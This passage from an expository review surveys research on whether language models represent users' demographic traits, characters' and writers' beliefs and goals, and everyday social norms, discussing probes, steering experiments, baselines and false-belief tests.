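Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed that the wording would have been enough. Garg trained a simple classifier, without a language model, on counts of words, pairs of words and short sequences of characters from the same invented conversations.

| Trait | Guessing the largest group | Word and character counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
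| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe falls within the margin of error of the simple classifier, and every control probe scores below it. Counts from the user's messages alone worked about as well as counts from the whole conversation. Accuracy rises with depth, which may mean that later layers make a trait easier for a linear probe to read, but the trait was already easy to read from the words.

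Garg proposes judging every probe against two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a simple description of the input can reach, such as these word counts. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anything could reach with the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe can show that a model has worked out something more only by scoring within it:

share of headroom recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

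If the ceiling is 1, the headroom for gender is 0.08, and the reading probe recovers about a quarter of it. For education, the share is negative. With so little headroom, a one-percentage-point difference changes the share greatly, so Garg relies here on comparing the accuracies directly.

Headroom can disappear because the floor is too high or the ceiling is too low. In Chen and colleagues' data, the floor is high because the wording almost reveals the answer. In other data, the ceiling may be low because even the full text contains too little evidence. For example, a two-line email asking to move a meeting may reveal nothing about the sender's education, in which case a probe would fail however well the model understood people.

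The result doesn't show whether the network has a user model, because the wording of these conversations gives the trait away, and a network without a user model could produce the same result. Garg draws the same conclusion and says that a proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the trait.

One of Garg's checks suggests how to design such a test. When Garg trained the word-counting classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data did not allow the test for education. The classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a pensioner or a woman. A probe that lost much less accuracy when trained on one source and tested on the other would be good evidence for a user model, but Chen and colleagues trained and tested theirs on a mix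 of both sources.

Probes have passed this kind of test for other properties. In earlier work that Garg re-analyses, researchers trained probes to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a classifier that used only the wording scored 0.49, no better than chance.

The sentiment unit looks weaker by Garg's measure, closing only about 5 per cent of the gap between the word-counting classifier's score and 100 per cent. The case for its importance rests on the network having learned it without labels and on the effect of changing it.

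### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues also changed the chatbot's activations to see how its answers changed. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on who was asking, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, once with its activations pushed towards one group and once towards a contrasting group, using the directions from the control probes. GPT-4 then judged which reply belonged to which group. It was right for 100 per cent of the questions on age and education, 97 per cent on socioeconomic status and 93 per cent on gender. Guessing would be right half the time.

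Changing the chatbot's activations along the directions that the probes found changes its answers. For example, when someone asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers changed its activations to represent the user's socioeconomic status as low, it said that there were no direct flights. Garg's word-counting baseline does not undermine this result, because a word-counting classifier has no activations to change.

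What the directions represent is less clear. Pushing the activations towards "low status" might change how the chatbot represents the user, or it might just make everything associated with low incomes more likely, including cheap flights with a stopover. In either case, GPT-4 could match the replies to the right group. The researchers also pushed the activations strongly across ten layers, which may never happen in ordinary conversations.

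The reading probes identified traits slightly more accurately than the control probes, but their directions were less effective at steering the chatbot's replies, with success rates between 80 and 93 per cent. The direction that is best for reading a trait is evidently not the one that most affects what the chatbot writes, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge a probe.

### Conversations with real people

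Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested models on real people's conversations with chatbots. The main collection contains 8,011 conversations by 1,500 people in 75 countries, who described their own backgrounds. The researchers showed conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model, and asked it to choose the user's group for each of seven traits. The scores below are F1 scores, which here amount to the percentage of correct answers.

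| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

The model beat the simplest strategy on only two traits. It predicted too often that users were male, aged 18 to 34 and native speakers of English. Probes on the later layers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly beat guessing, but not by much. For pairs of equally common groups, their best scores were around 70, where chance is 50.

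These results are far below the 98 per cent accuracy on invented conversations and the 85 per cent on Reddit users. A single conversation with a chatbot contains much less evidence than years of comments in forums full of personal details, and nobody had told these users to make their gender obvious. The test may also underestimate what Kimi can do, because the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning to save money. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, adding a reasoning step multiplied the number of correct matches by ten.

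Poor scores on traits like marital status are only weak evidence against the thesis, because tracking a trait doesn't improve prediction unless the trait affects the text. Someone's marital status may have no effect on how they ask for a pasta recipe. English proficiency affects almost every sentence, and both Kimi and the probes did best on it.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then followed the conversations with questions about matters such as salaries, and examined what influenced the advice. The topic of the earlier conversation mattered far more than the user's background. When two users from the same demographic group had discussed the same topic, the salaries Gemma recommended to them differed by an average of $1,483. The difference was $1,508 if they came from different groups, and $1,677 if they came from the same group but had discussed different topics.

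However, people from different groups tend to raise different topics. Younger users more often discuss looking for a job, and discussing a job search leads the model to recommend lower salaries. Younger users therefore receive slightly lower recommendations on average, even if the model has inferred nothing about their age.

### Inferring a trait and applying a stereotype

Inferring a trait and applying a stereotype both start from an association between a cue and a group. They differ in how much weight the cue gets and whether better evidence overrides it. A commuter's complaint about hook turns is strong evidence that they live in or near Melbourne, because hardly anyone elsewhere complains about them. Liking miso soup is only weak evidence of someone's race, because many people who eat it are not Asian, and it should count for almost nothing once the person has said they are white.

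Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested models on this kind of cue in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using 14,000 conversations they built from templates. In each conversation, a simulated user introduces themselves, with or without stating which group they belong to, and then asks for advice in six further messages about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In some conversations the items are neutral, such as bread, and in others they are stereotypically associated with a particular group. The researchers trained probes only on the introductions.

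When users had said nothing about race but mentioned stereotypically Asian items, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified them as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the items were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. These probes come closer to passing Garg's test than Chen and colleagues' do, because "miso soup" has no words or letter sequences in common with the word "Asian" in an introduction, so the models must have connected the two. But a probe might detect only that the conversation is associated with Asia, not that the model represents the user as Asian.

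The models' answers suggest that they do draw some conclusions about users. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian content, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival of "my culture" and filled it with Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when users asked what their race or gender was, the models named the group that the stereotypes suggested at most 2 per cent of the time, so asking a chatbot about its assumptions is a poor way to discover them.

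Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. This happened in Gemma when white or non-binary users mentioned interests associated with another group, and when users of any other race mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests. In all these cases, Gemma's probe indicated the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 per cent of conversations and the stated group in 24 to 39 per cent. Llama was less affected, but its probe still indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

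An ideal predictor would rarely make this mistake, but one that treats related interests as independent evidence easily could. Suppose each of six interests is four times as common among women as among men, and one user in a thousand misstates their gender. If a user says he is a man and mentions one of these interests, the probability that the user is a woman is only 0.4 per cent. If the user mentions all six and the predictor treats them as independent, its estimate rises to 80 per cent. But a man who enjoys clothing design is more likely than other men to enjoy related hobbies, so the later interests should add very little evidence. The experiment doesn't establish whether Gemma makes this error.

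Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by steering a model's activations towards the user's stated group. Stopping a model from guessing was harder. When they steered towards "no information" for users who had stated nothing, the answers often mentioned the stereotyped group even more.

A cue can also change a model's output without any inference about the person. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite each of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One style included features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other used the more direct phrasing associated with men. Across four models, requests in the first style tended to produce plainer and less formal documents, especially for emails and job applications. The complexity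 of the request explained at most about a third of the variation in the complexity of the response, so the models were not simply matching the request's style.

Van Koevering and Field then told the model to sign the document with a typical man's or woman's name. The names had almost no effect, but the phrasing still did. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe identified the style with 98.8 per cent accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7 per cent. The high accuracy for style is unsurprising because the two versions differ in wording by design, and counting hedges and tag questions might work nearly as well.

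Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use phrasing as a proxy for gender. If so, it is odd that the name at the bottom of the letter, a more explicit sign of gender, changed nothing, although that name is weak evidence about who is typing the request. A simpler explanation is that the models respond directly to tentative phrasing, whoever uses it. Researchers could test the two explanations by changing a model's representation of the user's gender, keeping the request the same, and checking whether the letter becomes plainer.

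## How models represent beliefs and goals

Beliefs and goals can change within a paragraph, unlike a writer's politics, which may stay the same for years. One text may also describe the beliefs of several people, so researchers must specify whose belief they mean before testing whether a model represents it.

### Whose belief?

Suppose a blogger writes a short story in which lightning splits an oak in a field on Monday. Tom is away and doesn't hear about it. On Tuesday, a second storm catches him in that field, so he shelters under an elm, and lightning hits it. The story ends, "He would have been perfectly safe under the oak."

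Tom, the character, believes that the oak is whole. The blogger knows that it is split, but evidently believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice. A chatbot will answer no if asked whether a tree that lightning has already struck is a safe shelter. To give the story's last word a high probability, a model has to use the blogger's mistaken belief. Information about Tom's state of mind doesn't help, and accurate information about lightning makes "oak" less likely.

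The model's own belief is the hardest of the three to define, because a model that learned from writers who disagree may not have one. Post-training may also shape the chatbot's answer as much as prediction does. The fact that the oak is split in the story is separate from all three beliefs.

### Facts about a described world

Andreas's main example of belief representation in real models concerns facts of this kind. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5, two transformers pretrained to restore missing or damaged parts of ordinary text. They trained the models further on two kinds of specialised text. One listed the contents of several beakers, followed by people's instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The other recorded adventure games with rooms, chests and keys.

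The researchers then trained linear probes to read each object's current state from the activations at the words that mention it. In the games, the probes got an object's full state right in 95 per cent of cases for BART and 97 per cent for T5, compared with 82 per cent for always guessing the most common final state. For the beakers, the probes scored about 75 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for assuming that nothing had changed. Networks trained only on the specialised text did no better than these simple guesses, so most of this ability came from pretraining. T5's probes got a whole scene right much less often, in 54 per cent of the game texts and 14 per cent of the beaker texts.

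To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took two texts that began with the same full beakers. Somebody drained the first beaker in the first text and the second beaker in the second text. The researchers copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first text, which should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty. The edit raised the share of instructions compatible with two empty beakers from 38 to 75 per cent for T5 and from 20 to 58 per cent for BART, but many instructions were still incompatible with that situation.

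The beaker texts give the writer, the reader and anyone in the laboratory the same information, so the experiment cannot distinguish beliefs from facts. The games come slightly closer to doing so. A player may not have opened a chest yet, and the probes had to distinguish false statements from ones whose truth was still unknown.

### False-belief stories

Psychologists test whether children can tell beliefs from facts by using stories in which a character misses an important event. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories of this type from the BigToM collection. In one, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a colleague swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

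The researchers added a statement to each story, such as that the jug contains oat milk. They labelled each statement twice, by whether Noor would believe it and by whether an all-knowing observer, the "oracle", would. They then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations of each attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Probes on many heads could predict the oracle's view. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing at Noor's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 per cent accurate.

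The wording revealed the users' traits in Chen and colleagues' invented conversations, but here it doesn't reveal Noor's belief. Noor accepts the oat-milk statement if she missed the swap and the almond-milk statement if she saw it. Neither "does not see" nor "oat" is evidence on its own, so a linear classifier that only counted words should get about half the answers right. The heads must already have combined whether Noor saw the swap with which milk is named in the statement.

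The oracle's view concerns the contents of a jug in an invented café, so representing it is closer to keeping track of the plot than to having an opinion. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless treat it as the model's own belief.

The researchers also steered the model while it answered questions with two options. Without steering, it usually assumed that characters knew the truth:

| Direction in which the researchers steered Mistral | Correct when the character saw the change | Correct when the character missed it | Both versions correct |
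|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| The character believes this | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| This is false | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| The character believes this and it is false | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Steering towards the character's belief alone had no useful effect, perhaps because the model's representation of the facts outweighed it. Steering towards a contrast between the character's belief and the facts nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. Although this direction was found with questions about beliefs, it also helped Mistral predict what mistaken characters would do.

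Steering worked much less well on a second chatbot, DeepSeek-7B. It raised the model's accuracy for mistaken characters from 47 to 74 per cent but lowered it for informed ones from 73 to 63 per cent, and the share of stories the model got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 per cent. Steering mostly made DeepSeek attribute false beliefs to characters more often, whether or not they held them.

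### How a model looks up a character's belief

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model gets from the story to the answer. They mainly studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, and the model proceeds as follows:

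1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. These marks are patterns in the activations.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also carries its own mark, "second drink".
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the last token of the prompt.
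4. It matches these copies with the ones at "coffee" and retrieves the mark "second drink", but not yet the word.
5. It uses "second drink" to find the token again and retrieves the word "coffee".

The researchers call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks. A model reading a story has no information about which question will follow, so it is efficient to leave labelled information where it occurs and fetch it later.

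Step 4 implies that for part of the computation, the model should hold the position of the answer rather than the answer itself. To test this, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla came first and the drinks were different, so the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the prompt's last token from this story into the original one. When they copied them after layer 56 of the network's 80, the model answered "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the original, as the account predicts.

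Some stories also included a sentence saying that Bob could observe Carla. In these stories, the model used a third lookback to fetch information about Carla, which let it answer questions about what Bob believed was in her cup. Between layers 24 and 31, editing the activations for that sentence alone or for the question alone did not change Bob's apparent knowledge. Editing both did, as expected if the model matches a label in one place with a copy in the other.

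The stories were very simple. Each had two characters, and the narrator stated who could see whom. A character who had not seen the other's actions was ignorant rather than mistaken, so the right answer was "unknown". The researchers also examined only 80 cases at a time, all of which the model answered correctly. However, Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in BigToM stories.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how language models, mostly base models, represent characters' false beliefs. Their texts were as short as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored both colours in the same kind of representation, and editing that representation changed answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally. A different part of the activations, at the end of the question,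 selected which colour to report.

The researchers copied this selecting part from a sentence describing what someone believed about a different object of a different colour. In every case, the model's answer then switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and the other object's colour never appeared. When they removed the selecting parts from the base model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy fell from 96 per cent to zero on beliefs and from 100 to 2 per cent on reality. This is strong evidence that the model ordinarily uses these parts, whereas it was uncertain whether the model ordinarily used the sentiment unit.

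Since these were base models, they must have learned this from text. *Mechanist* (2026) supports the same conclusion with Pythia, a family of base models. It identifies separate attention heads for personal beliefs and for beliefs attributed to others, and traces how these heads form during pretraining as the model gets better at the corresponding tasks.

### Social reasoning and ordinary record-keeping

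Lookbacks could be useful for many things besides beliefs, such as tracking which key opens which door, so models may have no mechanism specifically for minds. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) investigated the related question of whether models use the same mechanisms for reasoning about mental states and for pragmatics, which is working out what people mean beyond their literal words. If they do, they may have a reusable "social world model" rather than a separate method for each test.

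Across 48 open models, scores on mental-state tasks and pragmatic tasks correlated at 0.68. This correlation alone proves little, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. But mental-state scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than scores on tests of grammar and simple inference did.

The researchers then looked for the responsible units in 20 of the models. They compared activations on stories that require reasoning about a mind with activations on similar stories that don't. In one story that does, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In one that doesn't, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both stories include a representation that doesn't match reality, but only in the first is it a person's belief. The researchers set the most responsive units, at most 1 per cent of the total, to zero.

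Accuracy fell on both mental-state and pragmatic tasks, but the researchers estimate that switching off the same number of the least responsive units caused about three quarters as large a drop. Scores on the language tests did not clearly fall. The researchers had also predicted that pragmatics would decline more than general language ability, but the results did not clearly support this. Switching off the units they found with stories about irony and deceit, which should matter most for pragmatics, did not have the predicted effect either.

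In a further test on selected models, switching off the responsive units harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed the social tasks. Entity tracking means following which object is where, much as Li and colleagues' models did with beakers. A model may therefore track Tom's belief about the keys with much the same mechanisms it uses to track the keys themselves. It would still represent the belief, since it contains the information and uses it, but "social world model" may be too specific a name for what it has learned.

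### What a writer is trying to do

Andreas describes a 2022 experiment that concerns a writer's aim. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. Given an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38 per cent of the questions truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. The figure rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had considered them carefully, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories.

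Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions, so for at least 38 per cent of them the model could produce a truthful answer but gave a different one after the conspiracy-theory prompt. It had learned more than the most popular answer to each question, and it adjusted its answers to the kind of person who seemed to be giving them, as the mixture argument predicts.

Andreas presents this as evidence that models represent desires, such as the desire to inform. But Professor Smith also has more accurate beliefs than a conspiracy theorist, who may be just as eager to inform people. The prompts change beliefs and desires together, so the experiment cannot show which the model used. It would be better to compare a conspiracy theorist with a well-informed liar, since they might give the same false answer about a vaccine but only the liar would get vaccinated. The helpful prompt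 also described the professor's aim explicitly, so the model did not have to infer it.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, examined whether models respond to what users want or to how they phrase it. A traveller in a hurry might ask for a quicker way to Terminal B or for directions to the gate of flight 718. If the model understands the traveller, the two requests should produce similar answers. The researchers divided the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to one:

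- **Intent:** variation between requests with different purposes.
- **Articulation:** variation between different wordings of the same request.
- **Residual:** variation between repeated answers to identical wording.

Researchers wrote 24 estimation tasks, on subjects such as travel and personal finance, and reworded them by translating them through several languages and back into English. Intent explained about 20 per cent of the variation for Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50 per cent for three larger Llama and Gemma models. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

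This is evidence about the person writing the prompt, but "intent" has a narrow meaning here. For example, changing the income in a tax question counts as changing the intent, but a model can respond to the new number without representing anyone's purpose. Wording also carries information about the writer that a model can use to predict what they will write, so sensitivity to wording isn't necessarily a failure.

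There is much less evidence about how networks represent goals internally than about how they represent beliefs. Andreas counts the sentiment unit as representing a simple communicative intention, to praise or criticise. The Manhattan taxi network represented the direction of a ride's destination, which is a goal of sorts. When Tsvilodub and colleagues searched for social units, they included stories about desires, such as one about a coach who wants to practise outdoors, but mixed them with stories about beliefs. None of these experiments did for goals what Steele and colleagues did for beliefs, which would require finding the network's representation of what a person wants and swapping it for another without changing its representation of the person's beliefs.

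### Altered stories and learned patterns

Critics of these tests point out that a model can pass them without representing anyone's mind. False-belief stories have appeared in psychology papers and textbooks for decades, so a model may have learned their usual answers. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) compare this to programming a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Psychologists use the mirror test to find out whether animals recognise themselves, and the robot would pass it without recognising itself.

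Hu and colleagues review the dispute that made the objection prominent. Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of classic false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. In 2023, Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make the models of the time fail. In one story, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". If the bag is transparent, Sam can see the popcorn, but a model that has learned the standard answer will still say that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate.

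Hu and colleagues think the two sides often mean different things by theory of mind. One side asks whether models give the same answers as people, and the other asks whether they reach those answers in the same way. They also warn that altered stories can be harder for reasons unrelated to minds, since realizing that people can see into a transparent bag takes some physical reasoning. On the other hand, developers may train new models on published test items, which would raise scores without improving the underlying ability.

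The lookback experiments partly answer this objection. A memorised answer could explain why a model outputs "coffee", but not easily why copying activations between stories makes it output "beer". The mechanism may still differ from the one people use, but that matters much less for whether models represent beliefs than for whether they have theory of mind in the stricter sense.

Results from newer models on altered tests are mixed. Steele and colleagues designed their stories to prevent models from passing by using shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. They varied the order so that a model could not pass by repeating the last colour. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, three with about 7 billion passed, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

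*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results from 41 open models, the largest with about 32 billion parameters. The models had to complete passages about a character who either was or wasn't present when someone moved an object. Steele and colleagues told their models who saw what, but these models had to infer it from who was in the room. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to the difference, and the best scored 74.5 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for people. Trott and colleagues did not test the closed models from leading companies, which would probably have done better. But *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes leading models as matching people on many theory-of-mind tests and failing after simple changes to the tests.

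Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models were more likely to choose the object's old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People often write "thinks" when the thought is doubtful or wrong, so a model can learn this association from the word alone, and people seem to use the same shortcut. The effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, but no model responded as strongly as people did to whether John had been in the room.

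### From characters to writers

The thesis is about writers, but most of these experiments are about characters or the facts of a story. The lightning story shows the difference:

| Evidence | What it tests | Equivalent in the lightning story |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Facts of the described world | The oak is split |
| Zhu and colleagues, Steele and colleagues | Facts and a character's belief | Tom believes the oak is whole |
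| Prakash and colleagues | What a character knows | Tom has not heard about Monday's storm |
| TruthfulQA prompts | The aims and beliefs of an answerer described in the prompt | The blogger is sincere but misinformed |
| Kunievsky and Evans | What a user is asking for | None, since the blogger makes no request |
| Andreas's artificial encyclopedia | The writer's beliefs | The blogger believes that lightning never strikes twice |

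Only the encyclopedia experiment directly tests whether a network infers a writer's unstated beliefs, and the encyclopedia's authors were artificial. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) separates beliefs that a speaker expresses in the first person from those of characters called James and Mary. The first-person beliefs do belong to the writer, but the model has little to infer because the writer states them.

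A model that represents characters well won't necessarily represent writers well, because narrators routinely report what characters see and think, while bloggers rarely point out their own misconceptions. The model has to infer a blogger's beliefs from what the blogger wrote, which is harder. In results that Zhu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4 correctly inferred a mistaken character's belief 98 per cent of the time from what the character had seen, but only 53 per cent of the time from what the character did, barely better than choosing at random between the two options. Newer models may well have improved, but writing is an action, so inferring a writer's beliefs is closer to the task GPT-4 did badly on.

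The methods that worked for characters could test this directly. Researchers could write many versions of the lightning story, independently varying whether the blogger accepts the myth, whether Tom has heard about Monday's storm and whether lightning really hit the oak. Earlier posts on the blog would reveal the blogger's view of lightning without mentioning trees. A probe for the blogger's belief should give the same result whatever Tom knows. Replacing that belief with its opposite should make "oak" a less likely last word but should not change the model's answer about what Tom thinks.

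## What models know about social norms in particular situations

Unlike Tom's belief about the oak, the rule against laughing at a funeral is shared by everyone there, though nobody announces it. Such norms are a demanding test of what a model can learn from text, partly because people who follow them can't always put them into words. Few could say exactly how close to stand to someone in conversation, for example. Norms also depend on the situation, since the same laugh would be welcome at a party an hour later.

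People write more about breaking norms than about following them, but their excuses, surprise and praise still help to reveal the norms, as the apology for a late train did. *AI for identifying social norm violation* uses emotions such as guilt to detect breaches automatically. The paper's rationale is that rules differ between cultures, while the emotions that follow a breach may differ much less. A model that can recognise embarrassment in one setting could therefore infer unstated rules in another.

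### Predicting Americans' ratings

Researchers have built several datasets to test models on everyday norms, including Social Chemistry 101, NormBank and EgoNormia. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) write that models did well on these tests when scenarios were clearly structured, but worse when the answer depended on a subtle detail of the context. Much of this work sorted behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, but Strimling and colleagues wanted to know whether models could match people's finer judgements.

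The researchers paired each of 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, with each of 15 situations, such as a bar, a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, a group of Americans, coincidentally also 555, each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). In May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating.

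The estimates explained 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.89). They missed the average by 0.68 points, and no participant's own ratings came as close. Decimals gave the model a small advantage, because participants could only choose whole numbers. When the researchers rounded its estimates, two participants beat it. They repeated the test in August 2025 with three newer models:

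| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it beat | Participants it beat with rounded estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-5 had the highest R², at 0.91, although its average error was larger than GPT-4.5's. It captured the relative appropriateness of the scenarios slightly better but placed them less accurately on the scale.

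These figures should be compared with a simple baseline, as Garg proposed for probes. Fighting is inappropriate almost everywhere and drinking water is acceptable almost everywhere, so a predictor with one score for each behaviour and one for each situation might do quite well. It would fail on behaviours such as shouting, which is far more appropriate at a football game than in a church. Such cases are what make norms hard to predict, and an overall R² doesn't show how much of the models' accuracy came from them.

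### Estimating an average and giving an opinion

The models and the participants also had different tasks. The models estimated the average rating, while the participants gave their own ratings. Suppose three people rate bringing a dog on a bus at 3, 5 and 7. The average is 5, so two of them are two points away from it, even if all three would have guessed the average correctly. A model that answers 5 has no error.

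Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider the comparison fair. They argue that when people rate a behaviour's appropriateness, they mainly report a shared standard as they perceive it, and only secondarily a personal preference. This is plausible for belching at a job interview but less so for dogs on buses, because some people like having dogs on buses more than others do.

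In a follow-up by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people estimated the average ratings for the same 555 scenarios, and six models clearly outperformed the average person. This is a weaker claim than beating every participant, but the comparison is fairer because people and models had the same task. Many people gave extreme answers even when asked for a population average, as though the only options were right and wrong.

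Different people made different mistakes, so averaging many people's estimates largely cancelled the mistakes out. Averaging the models' estimates barely helped, because the models made similar mistakes. Combining people's estimates with the models' estimates gave the most accurate results.

A language model should also be good at estimating an average over many people, because it has learned from an enormous number of writers, while each participant has only their own experience to draw on. Success on this task shows that a model has information about a group's standards, but it doesn't require the model to represent any individual's view.

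### Mistakes that models share

The largest errors suggest where this information comes from. The table gives the average human rating and each model's estimate for five of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst.

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
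| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |

Three of the four models rated reading in church as less appropriate than people did, while GPT-5 rated it as more appropriate. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture, whereas those three models interpreted the phrase as reading privately during the service. If so, the three models may have misunderstood what "read in church" usually means, even if they were right that a novel is out of place there.

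All four models overestimated how appropriate it is to kiss at the movies. Novels and films often present it as romantic and seldom mention the people sitting behind the couple, so we should expect this kind of error from a predictor that learns from what people choose to write. All four models also underestimated how appropriate it is to mumble at the movies. Mumbling usually seems like a fault, but it is the considerate way to speak in a cinema.

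Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues think that some social understanding may require more than patterns in text. The shared errors fit that explanation, but they would also arise if the companies had trained their models on much the same text. Some errors were clearly avoidable. GPT-5 was off by only 0.19 points on reading in class, while Claude Sonnet 4 was off by 5.74, and the three newer models came much closer than GPT-4.5 on waving to a friend.

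### Norms in 90 societies

Americans write a large share of the English text on the web, so their norms should be among the easiest for a model to learn. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested whether models can also predict how norms differ between societies. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Four newer models estimated each society's average rating for all 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

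| Model | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Correlation across societies, for one scenario | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models predicted well which scenarios people in a typical society find more acceptable. They predicted poorly which societies object most to a particular behaviour, and they greatly understated the differences between societies. Correcting for sampling error in the survey and for variation in the models' answers raised the correlations across societies to only 0.26–0.40.

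The models understate the differences between societies, but this is a less serious fault than the weak correlation between their estimates and the true values. A forecaster who is unsure how societies differ should keep the estimates close together. If the estimates correlate with the true values at 0.3, the squared error is smallest when their spread is 0.3 times the true spread. The spread of the models' estimates was 0.43 to 0.49 times the true spread, so on average the models separated the societies more than their accuracy justified.

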